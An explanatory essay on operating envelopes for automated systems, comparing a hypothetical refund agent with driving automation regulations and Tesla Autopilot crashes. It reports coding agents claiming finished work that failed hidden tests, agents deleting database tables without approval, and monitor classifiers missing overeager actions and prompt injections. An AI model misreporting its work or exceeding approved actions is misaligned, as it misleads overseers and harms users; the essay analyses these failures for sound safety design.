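The attributes of a software agent's surroundings fall into three kinds. Ordinary code can read some exactly, others need a classifier (a model that assigns a label and is sometimes wrong), and the agent cannot observe the rest when it acts. The table sorts some attributes of the retailer's refund agent into these kinds.

| Attribute | Kind | Source of the value | Remaining problem |
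|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name and refund amount | Read exactly | The tool call | Another tool may have the same effect |
| Domain of an e-mail address | Read exactly | The tool call | Anyone may be reading the mailbox |
| Refunds to this customer in 30 days | Read exactly | A counter outside the model | One person may have several accounts |
| Whether a ticket is a complaint | Inferred | A classifier that reads the ticket | Customers are vague, sarcastic or dishonest |
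| Whether an action is destructive | Inferred | A classifier that reads the call and its context | The harm depends on what the target is for |
| Whether the lamp is really broken | Invisible | Only the customer's account or a photo | Either may be false |
| What a recipient will do with an e-mail | Invisible | Nothing before the e-mail goes out | The agent can't take it back |

Software can measure the attributes in the top rows exactly, so they suit hard limits. A gateway reads a refund of 150 pounds as exactly 150 pounds, whereas a rain gauge always has some error. An operating envelope can also include an inferred attribute if the attribute's definition states the classifier's error rates, much as a sensor's data sheet states its accuracy.

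An operating envelope should use only conditions that can be checked while the agent runs. For example, a rule can forbid e-mails that contain another customer's address, but it shouldn't depend on whether the recipient will misuse the information, which is impossible to check. PAS 1883 similarly describes traffic by density and type of road user, which sensors can detect, and has no attribute for whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

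Sometimes an inferred attribute has no definite value. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines instructions that leave the operation, the object or the scope unstated. If a manager tells the refund agent to "sort out the old lamp orders", a classifier can't determine whether that authorises refunds, because the manager may not have decided. The agent can resolve this by asking the manager, but not by using a better classifier.

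### Who takes the reading

The agent could report on itself, which would take little extra work because it has already read the ticket, but its reports can be misleading. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI finished one task with a message that it had implemented both functions, but its code failed the only hidden test. On another task, OpenCode reported that its one test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests. These two cases don't show how often this happens, but an operator who relied on the messages would have recorded both tasks as complete.

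Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks, using a separate classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or tool results. Therefore, neither the agent's arguments for an action nor hostile text in a web page reaches the classifier.

Because of this independence, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the ID from a query or made it up. Anthropic found that adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user approved. The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

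The retailer couldn't copy this arrangement directly for its refund agent, because the agent's instructions come from customers, who can't authorise a refund. Conseca suits the agent poorly for the same reason. The retailer's monitor would have to treat the ticket as a claim to check.

### Fifty real exits and a hundred false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 0.5 percent of them, or 50, lie outside its envelope. A monitor catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It catches about 50 and raises about 100 false alarms, because 1 percent of 9,950 is 99.5. Only a third of its alarms are real. In general, if $p$ is the share of actions outside the envelope, $c$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

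$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

The result depends heavily on $p$. If 5 percent of actions were outside the envelope, 84 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be real, and if half were, 99 percent would be. A test set in which half the actions are outside the envelope therefore makes a monitor's alarms look far more trustworthy than they will be in use.

Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode that can replace the assumed ones. A fast filter checks each action first, and a slower stage that writes out its reasoning rechecks any that the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4 percent. On 52 real overeager actions, the filter alone missed 6.6 percent and the two stages together missed 17 percent. The table applies these rates to the same imaginary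 day.

| Monitor | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 33% |
| Auto mode, fast filter alone | 46.7 | 3.3 | 845.8 | 5% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 41.5 | 8.5 | 39.8 | 51% |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms but lets through five more bad actions. That is a reasonable trade for a coding agent, where a false alarm usually means one retry. It would be harder to accept for payments to strangers, and the retailer might prefer to have staff look at more alarms.

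A retailer can also reduce false alarms without a better classifier by checking exact attributes first. If 8,000 of the 10,000 actions are lookups and every real exit is among the other 2,000, the assumed monitor needs to examine only those 2,000 and raises about 20 false alarms instead of 100. Claude Code similarly allows tools that can't change anything and file edits inside the project, and sends the rest to a classifier.

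### Error rates in use and under stress

The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 actions, or about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The full check missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. It seems easier to infer whether an action is dangerous than whether somebody agreed to it.

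Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with 1,053 paid testers. Researchers replaced one permission prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

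The result suggests that many testers approved prompts by habit. The gap may be smaller in real work, because the testers weren't using their own code and had little to lose. The company was also studying its own product. Still, only a very large correction would bring 13.6 percent close to 89 percent.

To test adversarial cases, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave it more context. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but most of that resistance came from the models themselves, since attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average without it. Codex's automatic review made a considerable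 difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a much worse result. The test's tasks deliberately place authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went too far (81 percent) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The classifier's miss rate was 70.3 percent on the 160 actions it handled. These figures imply that the classifier missed 64 of the 115 actions and that the earlier, exact rules let through the other 51.

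This doesn't contradict the 17 percent, because the two tests used very different actions. An error rate is incomplete without a description of the cases it was measured on, just as a rainfall figure is incomplete without its interval. Filtering with exact rules reduces false alarms, but it can also let harmful actions through, because a file edit inside the project can be the wrong edit.

### Measurable proxies

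When an attribute is too vague to measure, a writer can replace it with something measurable that usually accompanies it. "Small depths" could become "standing water up to 3 cm", and "destructive action" could become a list of commands. Different people can check the substitute quickly and get the same answer, but it may not always match what the writer cared about.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents could reach production databases without approval. Two agents issued `DROP TABLE`, the database command that deletes a whole table. The deletions did no harm because both tables were temporary, and the developers had just created them and meant to rebuild them. The team's controls could not have distinguished these tables from important ones beforehand. A rule against `DROP TABLE` would have blocked both harmless deletions, but it would miss a command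 that empties an important table without deleting it.

Adding a second measurement often works better than lengthening the list of commands. For instance, the database could supply the table's age and owner. Anthropic has made changes of this kind to auto mode, replacing guesses with facts that software can look up. The classifier now has information on whether there are unsaved changes to code before a command that could discard them, and it checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent uploads code there.

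A precise proxy can also measure the wrong thing. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code opened the file of project rules with an explicit tool call in 23 of 60 steps under one arrangement and 49 of 60 under another. The study warns that these counts don't show how often the model read the rules, presumably because the rules can reach the model without such a call. An operator who used file openings as a proxy for whether the agent knows the rules could therefore miss cases where it had the rules without opening the file.

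The refund agent also has to deal with customers who, unlike weather, can change their behavior in response to a proxy. The retailer could replace "is this a complaint?" with the reason the customer picks from a menu, which software can read exactly. But if "arrived damaged" brings a refund within minutes and "changed my mind" brings a returns form, some people who changed their minds will report damage. The retailer would have to keep checking the proxy, for example by having staff judge 200 random tickets a month without seeing the menu choice. If a growing share of "damaged" tickets describe intact lamps, customers have probably learned which option gets a faster refund.

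## What the system does when it leaves its domain

When a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a cloudburst, its driving system has to keep steering until a person takes control or the car stops. Engineers call the stopped state the minimal risk condition, and the driving that leads to it the minimal risk manoeuvre. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* defines the condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't complete its trip, and lists departure from the ODD among the possible reasons. BSI's previous definition, from January 2020, described the state in which a collision is least likely. BSI dropped that claim five months later, which was sensible, since a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway is stable but still in considerable danger.

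### Ten seconds to take over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets times for this sequence in cars with automated lane keeping. Once the driver switches it on, the system steers, accelerates and brakes at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation first took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The timings below come from the January 2023 version.

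The system can start only if several conditions are met, including the right type of road and suitable weather. If one is no longer met, the car must normally issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. The table shows how soon the car must issue it.

| Trigger | Example | Latest time for the request |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The motorway exit on the route | Early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing |
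| Unplanned event | Road works, bad weather, missing lane markings | On detection |
| Failure | A broken sensor | Immediately on detection |
| Absent driver | Out of the seat for more than one second, or seat belt undone | As soon as the condition is met |
| Unavailable driver | Too few signs of alertness in the last 30 seconds | After 15 seconds of warnings |

While the takeover request is active, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it shouldn't stop unless the traffic requires it. It suspends any film or game on its screens and must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver hasn't responded, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request started. It then switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder.

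At speed $v$ and braking rate $a$, a car that waits 10 seconds without slowing and then brakes to a halt covers

$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 130 km/h, a car that brakes at 4.0 m/s² travels 361 metres while waiting and 163 metres while braking, or 524 metres in about 19 seconds. The request therefore has to come more than half a kilometre before a motorway exit. In a sudden cloudburst, the car drives those 524 metres in rain it wasn't designed for. The declared rain limit has to be far enough below what the car can really handle to cover those 19 seconds.

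The car can sometimes avoid the request by slowing down early, since Regulation No. 157 requires it to adapt its speed to the weather and the road. This is a degraded mode, in which the system does less but stays inside its domain. The regulation forbids another kind of degraded mode. When the system switches off, emergency braking stays available, but the car may not automatically fall back to a lesser function that continuously steers or controls speed, presumably because the driver might think the full system was still working.

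Hard braking to avoid a collision doesn't count as leaving the domain, and the system keeps operating after such an emergency manoeuvre. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, it switches off. The car then stays where it is until the driver moves it, and the driver has to restart the engine before reactivating the system. The imaginary retailer needs the same distinction for its refund agent. If the gateway blocks a refund of 750 pounds, the agent can go on to the next ticket. But if the payment service starts to read pounds as pence, all refunds should stop until a member of staff restarts them.

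### The regulation that is not yet in force

Lane keeping assumes a driver in the seat. In June 2026, a United Nations forum voted for rules that also cover vehicles without one. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The vote did not make them law. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It would take effect on adoption, around 30 January 2027 at the earliest. A parallel text under another treaty becomes binding only when countries write it into their own law.

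*The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of driving feature under the new rules. One kind relies on a fallback user, a person who takes over on request, and the system must check that this person is ready. If the fallback user is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". The other kind has no fallback user, so the vehicle always has to reach that condition by itself.

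The new term is weaker than "minimal", and the requirements are also less specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, the rules state when a vehicle must reach the condition but not how, or where it should end up. Under the guidance, the vehicle is expected to stop fully with the parking brake on, and could do so in its lane, on the shoulder or at the nearest parking spot. By contrast, the minimal risk manoeuvre standards that BSI describes cover the vehicle's behaviour from the start of the manoeuvre to the standstill, but not the decision to begin it.

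This looseness matches the general approach of the new rules. In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits rules that must cover shuttles, lorries and private cars, because a requirement for ten seconds' notice is meaningless in a vehicle with nobody to notify, but it makes the quality of a stop harder to judge.

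SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an April proposal for the guidance, clarifies that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the ODD. A second April proposal, SAE's *ADS* (2026), covers what manufacturers have to report and notes that the regulation doesn't define an "unsafe stop location". On SAE's reading, a manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach the mitigated risk condition, but that item doesn't require a report on one that reaches it in a dangerous place. A driverless taxi that stops on a level crossing might therefore never appear in the figures for that item.

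China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it requires Level 3 systems to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, whereas Regulation No. 157 requires this only of systems approved for more than 60 km/h.

### A refund that stops halfway

Stopping works for vehicles because the main danger comes from their motion. When an agent stops, it makes no more calls, but its earlier changes stay in place and people act on them. Suppose a refund of 150 pounds takes four steps, in the order shown here.

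| Last step before the agent stops | What it leaves behind | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Nothing has changed | Staff can start afresh |
| Debit the retailer's ledger | The books show a refund that nobody has received | Staff tell the customer that the money is on its way |
| Pay the customer's card | The customer has the money but no explanation | The customer may write again and get a second refund |
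| Send the confirmation | A complete refund | None |

In the middle two rows, stopping the agent leaves the fault in place. Restarting it may make the fault worse, because a new session without a record of the ledger entry could debit the ledger a second time.

Vehicles have one close counterpart, the lane change, because a car that stops halfway blocks two lanes. Under Regulation No. 157, the system may not begin an ordinary lane change if a takeover request is known to be due during the change, or if the system predicts that the car will come to a standstill before finishing. If the system has to abandon the change, it steers back into the original lane when traffic allows. If traffic traps the car between lanes, the car should finish the change or go back at the next opportunity. A refund needs much the same rules, but it has more steps, and some of them cannot be undone.

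### Refusing, asking and handing over

The simplest response is to refuse before starting. If the ticket is in Polish or the payment service is down, the agent passes the ticket to staff before changing anything. Software outside the model should make this check where it can, just as the car blocks activation instead of relying on the driver's judgement. The check can't catch every problem, because the payment service may fail just after the check passes.

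An agent can also pause and ask a person. Pausing is easier for an agent than for a car, because a ticket can wait until morning if no step is half done, while a car at 130 km/h travels another 36 metres every second. But an agent has nobody sitting beside it to answer. Regulation No. 157 requires at least two signs, such as blinking or head movement, that the driver has been available within the last 30 seconds. The retailer's software could similarly check that a member of staff is on shift before the agent starts a task that may need their help.

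For every question it asks, the system also needs a set response in case nobody answers. The car stops. Refund software should never treat silence as approval, and when someone answers, it should check the order again because the parcel may have arrived in the meantime. Asking staff also does little good if they approve requests by habit.

A handover transfers the whole ticket to a member of staff, who needs a record of what the agent has done. Opening the ticket doesn't show them which tool calls the agent has made, whereas a driver who takes the wheel can see the road. The record should list the completed steps, any call without a reply, and anything the agent has promised the customer. The gateway's log is a better source for the calls than the agent's summary, since agents have reported work as finished when it wasn't.

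Staff also need to know when the agent is in a degraded mode. While the payment service is down, the agent could still answer questions about deliveries. But if its replies don't mention the outage, customers will keep expecting it to issue refunds.

### Undoing a step, and steps that stay done

Databases use transactions to handle half-finished work. A program groups several changes and commits them together. If it fails before the commit, the database rolls back the whole group, so the ledger debit and the note on the ticket either both take effect or neither does. This works only for changes inside the database, so rolling back the ledger doesn't retrieve money already sent to a customer's card.

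For work that spans several systems, engineers pair each step with a compensating action that offsets it, such as a £150 credit for a £150 debit. If the agent has debited the ledger and marked the ticket as refunded but can't make the payment, software can compensate for those steps in reverse order by reopening the ticket and then crediting the ledger. Unlike a rollback, this leaves both the debit and the credit in the ledger, and someone may have acted on the debit before the credit appeared. A compensating action can also fail, so the software must be able to repeat it without crediting the ledger twice.

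Some steps have no real compensation. The retailer can ask a customer to return a refund, but the customer may refuse. A second e-mail can correct a wrong amount in the first, but it cannot undo the disclosure of another customer's address. Deleting the only copy of a record is also irreversible. Such steps should come as late in the sequence as possible, and the system should check current conditions immediately before each one. In the refund, these steps are the payment and the confirmation. The payment should come first because, if the system stops between them, an unexplained payment of 150 pounds is a smaller problem than a promised refund that never arrives.

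If the agent leaves its domain after the payment has gone through, its system should complete the refund and then stop. This means acting outside the domain for a few seconds, like a car that keeps driving while it waits for the driver. If the agent left its domain because the model can no longer be trusted with the ticket, the model shouldn't write the confirmation. A fixed routine can update the ticket and send a standard message instead.

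The hardest case is a payment call that gets no reply. The provider may have paid the customer before the connection failed, or it may never have received the call. Until the software knows which happened, it can't safely reverse the ledger entry or confirm the refund. It should freeze the ticket and look up the payment by its reference number. It can safely repeat the call only if the provider recognises the reference and ignores duplicates.

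The retailer can avoid much of this by putting the ledger entry and the payment behind a single tool, with ordinary code to handle failures between them. The model then cannot stop halfway. The gateway should also check every limit, and reserve the money in the daily budget, before the first step. Otherwise the budget could run out after the ledger entry, and the limit itself would stop the task before the payment.

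### A safe state for each class of action

ISO's ODD standard can leave out how a vehicle should respond when it exits its domain, because a standstill is a suitable end state for nearly every trip and the remaining choice is mostly where to stop. The refund agent's actions need different end states, so its operating envelope has to specify one for each class of action and how to reach it.

| Class of action | Safe state | How to reach it |
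|---|---|---|
| Lookup | No further calls | Stop at once |
| Change inside the retailer's database | The records as they were before the task | Roll back the transaction |
| Refund, before the payment call | No net debit and an open ticket | Reverse the ledger entry, then hand over |
| Refund, after the payment | Ledger, ticket and message all agree | Complete by a fixed routine, then stop |
| Refund, outcome unknown | Frozen ticket and no second payment | Look up the reference, then hand over |
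| E-mail | An unsent draft | Hold it for staff |
| Bulk job | Some items complete, the others untouched | Finish the current item and list the rest |

The refund has three rows because its safe state changes as the work proceeds. The developers can test the entries on a dummy account by cutting the agent off before and after the reply to each call, then comparing the records with the table.

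## Tesla Autopilot: a declared domain that the car did not enforce

A system can respond at the edge of its domain only if its developer has connected the written limits to the controls. In the well-documented case of Autopilot, Tesla published limits and mostly left drivers to observe them. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they form a Level 2 system, so the driver must always watch the road and be ready to take over.

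Two American federal bodies produced most of the evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't enforce them. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, can make manufacturers recall defective cars.

### Williston: the right label on the wrong road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, killing the driver.

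US-27A has four lanes and an earth median, but side roads join it directly. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Traffic can join or leave a limited-access road only by ramps. NTSB board member Christopher Hart pointed out that the warning was ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway. Another passage in the manual was clearer, mentioning only freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps.

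The Board distinguishes between hard constraints, which the car imposes, and soft ones, which exist only as text on the screen or in the manual. Autopilot's speed cap and its requirement that the driver wear a seat belt before it would start were hard constraints, while its restriction to certain types of road was soft.

The car's software classified roads by whether they had a central divider. State Road 24, the two-lane road on which the trip began, had none, so the software treated it as "non-preferred", but the only consequence was a speed cap of 5 mph above the limit. US-27A, where the crash happened, was "preferred" and had a cap of 90 mph. Blocking Autopilot on non-preferred roads would have prevented its use on State Road 24 but not on US-27A, because the label did not account for ramps, which the manual's limit depended on.

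The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, which it linked to overreliance on Autopilot. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The Board listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, partly because it let the driver use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

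The Board then asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the manufacturers did so. Tesla's September 2016 software update tied the timing of its hands-on-wheel warnings to the "preferred" label and locked drivers out of Autosteer for up to an hour after three warnings. But drivers could still switch on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

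### Mountain View and Delray Beach

On 23 March 2018, a Model X with Autopilot on was travelling on the US-101 motorway in Mountain View, California. Autosteer moved it left into the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit ramp. The car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) concludes that the driver would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired the cushion.

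By then, Tesla showed drivers Autosteer's limits on the car's screen before they could enable it. The text described a system for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, and told drivers not to use it where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". US-101 met the conditions on road type, but its markings had faded near the crash site. Tesla gave no threshold for "faded", so it is hard to tell whether the car was outside its declared domain. To enforce this limit, the car would also have needed to assess the markings with its own vision system, and the Board traced the steering error to that system's software. The system briefly lost its prediction of the lane lines as the car steered left, but it didn't alert the driver.

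The third crash closely resembled the first. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how, at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, struck a lorry crossing US Highway 441 from a farm's private driveway, killing the car's driver. Autopilot was on, and the car was travelling at 68 mph in a 55 mph zone. More than 34 roads and driveways joined the highway within the surrounding five miles.

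The table shows whether a block on roads with cross-traffic would have prevented the use of Autopilot at each site.

| Crash | Road | Declared condition in question | Would the block have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Divided highway with side roads | Access by ramps only | Yes |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Motorway with faded markings | Clear lane markings | No |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Highway with driveways | No cross-traffic | Yes |

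The NTSB had asked for such a restriction 18 months before the Delray Beach crash. NHTSA had replied that it had no plans to develop a way to verify the restriction and would act if it found a defect. The NTSB concluded that the crash might not have happened if NHTSA had acted on the request. This is plausible, but a driver without Autopilot could also have hit a lorry that pulled out in front of him without stopping.

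### Tesla's case for leaving the choice to the driver

Five of the six manufacturers told the Board what they were doing to restrict their systems. Tesla did not formally respond to the Board's recommendation, but it told investigators that operational design domain limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where to use them. It added that drivers could safely use Autopilot on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive and ready to take control.

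The first claim is wrong if taken literally. SAE's definition of an ODD covers every driving automation system from Level 1 up, and Tesla had described Autopilot's operating conditions in its own manual. Tesla's stronger argument is that these conditions don't need enforcement at Level 2. A Level 3 car has to recognise the edge of its domain because its driver may be watching a film, whereas a Level 2 driver should already be watching for crossing lorries. Blocking Autopilot outside its domain would also take lane-keeping away from attentive drivers on ordinary roads, where it may help them.

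The argument depends on how many drivers stay attentive. The Board cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods, especially when it usually works. It asked Tesla for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on. Tesla's lawyers replied that the company had none and relied on engineering experience, complaints, social media and reviews of incidents. Tesla therefore had little evidence that drivers usually met its condition for safe use. The car also already enforced seat belt use and speed caps, so Tesla did not leave every decision to the driver.

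PAS 1883, by contrast, says in a note to clause 4 that drivers "should not be able to activate" a Level 1 or Level 2 feature when its ODD conditions are not met. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, had made a similar point to NHTSA in 2016.

The note doesn't show that Tesla broke a rule. PAS 1883 came out after all three crashes and was written for Levels 3 and 4. Its notes are not requirements, and another states only that the text "may also be relevant" to the lower levels. The note covers only activation, so it doesn't address a driver who switches the feature on correctly and then follows the road past the end of the motorway. Blocking the feature at that point would require the same kind of takeover request and safe stop that a Level 3 car has.

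### What NHTSA counted

NHTSA investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash, in a case it lists as covering 43,781 cars, and closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect. NTSB later criticised NHTSA for not analysing the likely consequences of drivers continuing to use Autopilot outside its domain.

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot on had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which it closed in April 2024. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and excluded about half from its main analysis, including 165 in which another vehicle was at fault and 131 in which the evidence was indeterminate. It sorted the remaining 467, a figure InsideEVs quotes from the closing report, into three groups.

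| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched Autosteer off | 111 |

These counts don't show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less likely, because they don't account for the number of miles driven with it on comparable roads. NTSB had asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report those miles. The groups also don't separate roads inside the declared domain from roads outside it, so the figures can't show how many crashes blocking Autopilot by road type would have prevented.

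In its closing summary, NHTSA found that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" didn't suit Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". It called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do. The agency also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

This diagnosis allows two remedies, supervising drivers more strictly or permitting the system in fewer places, and the recall mostly adopted the first. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, filed on 12 December 2023, covers 2,031,220 cars and estimates that all of them have the defect. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Digital Dealer reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed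 to the recall.

Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. An attentive driver could still use Autosteer on a road with cross-traffic.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate, and listed 20 crashes. Quartz reports that the regulator was concerned about crashes in updated cars and the results of its own preliminary tests. NHTSA also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. A safeguard with those properties is closer to a soft constraint than a hard one. Opening a recall query doesn't establish that the remedy failed, though.

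### The Benavides verdict and after

In April 2019, a Model S with Autopilot on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked car that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside, killing her and seriously injuring him. At the trial in Miami, their lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. Tesla replied that the driver alone was responsible. He was speeding, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

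On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury considered claims of defective design and failure to warn. It also heard about the driver monitoring and Tesla's marketing, so its verdict doesn't show how much the missing road restriction mattered. Other courts have been more favourable to Tesla. Two California juries found for the company in Autopilot cases in 2023. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled that the family of the driver killed in Delray Beach could not seek punitive damages, although that case also concerned a road outside the declared domain. Tesla settled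 the Mountain View family's claim in April 2024, just before trial.

Hart warned in 2017 that ordinary drivers might take "Autopilot" to mean they needn't pay attention. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the term in marketing was misleading. Two months later, the department dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence, after the company stopped using the term that way in the state.

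Tesla has promoted Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Level 2 system intended for city streets as well as motorways. This narrows the gap between the roads the system is intended for and the roads where drivers use it, but by widening the declared domain rather than restricting use. Weather and light remain a problem. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the system can detect and respond to poor visibility, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

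### Super Cruise and a list of approved roads

By contrast, General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system introduced on a Cadillac in 2017, starts only on roads in GM's own map. The map at first covered about 130,000 miles of divided, limited-access highway in the United States and Canada, so the system would not start on a road like US-27A.

The car can look up the road on the map instead of working out from its cameras whether a lorry might cross ahead, because somebody at GM has already classified it. But the restriction depends on which roads GM includes, and GM has since added some undivided highways. A driver therefore can't assume that every road where Super Cruise works has a central divider.

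GM said in October 2025 that customers had driven 700 million miles with Super Cruise without a single reported crash attributed to it. That is encouraging, but the claim depends on who decides which crashes to attribute to the system. Limited-access highways also have fewer crashes per mile than ordinary roads, whoever is driving. And Super Cruise has used a camera to check the driver's attention from the start, so even a fair comparison with Autopilot wouldn't isolate the effect of the map.

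Using a map to limit a system to approved roads doesn't remove hazards such as bends, faded paint and broken-down cars. Ford's BlueCruise also works hands-free only on approved highways, but in early 2024, Ford cars with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles at night in two crashes that killed three people. In tests cited by NTSB, the American Automobile Association found that most of the Level 2 systems it tried couldn't stay in lane on curved stretches of freeway.

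### Three gaps

The Autopilot cases involve three separate gaps, and closing one doesn't close the others.

The first gap is between what the developer declares and what the system can detect. Tesla's manual warned against using cruise control where "traffic conditions are constantly changing", but no sensor measures that, and two people could disagree about whether a given road qualifies. The Mountain View crash is mainly an example of this gap. The Williston crash is partly one, because the car could tell whether a road had a divider but didn't apply the manual's test of whether traffic joined by ramps. A developer can close this gap by improving the sensors or by restating the limit as something the system can check, as GM did with its map.

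The second gap is between detecting a condition and blocking the feature. On State Road 24, the car's software classified the road as unsuitable but only lowered the speed cap. This gap is usually the easiest to close technically, because the system already detects the condition, but it may be the hardest commercially, because customers notice when a feature they paid for won't start. Tesla's argument about the driver's responsibility is a defence of leaving this gap open.

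The third is between what the system blocks and what the user believes. A driver who can switch Autopilot on may reasonably conclude that the road is suitable, regardless of the manual. Blocking can strengthen this belief. If a system won't start on most roads, its driver may trust it more where it does start, and pay less attention to a stationary car ahead. In the 111 crashes after unintentional disengagement, drivers may also have wrongly thought that the car was still steering.

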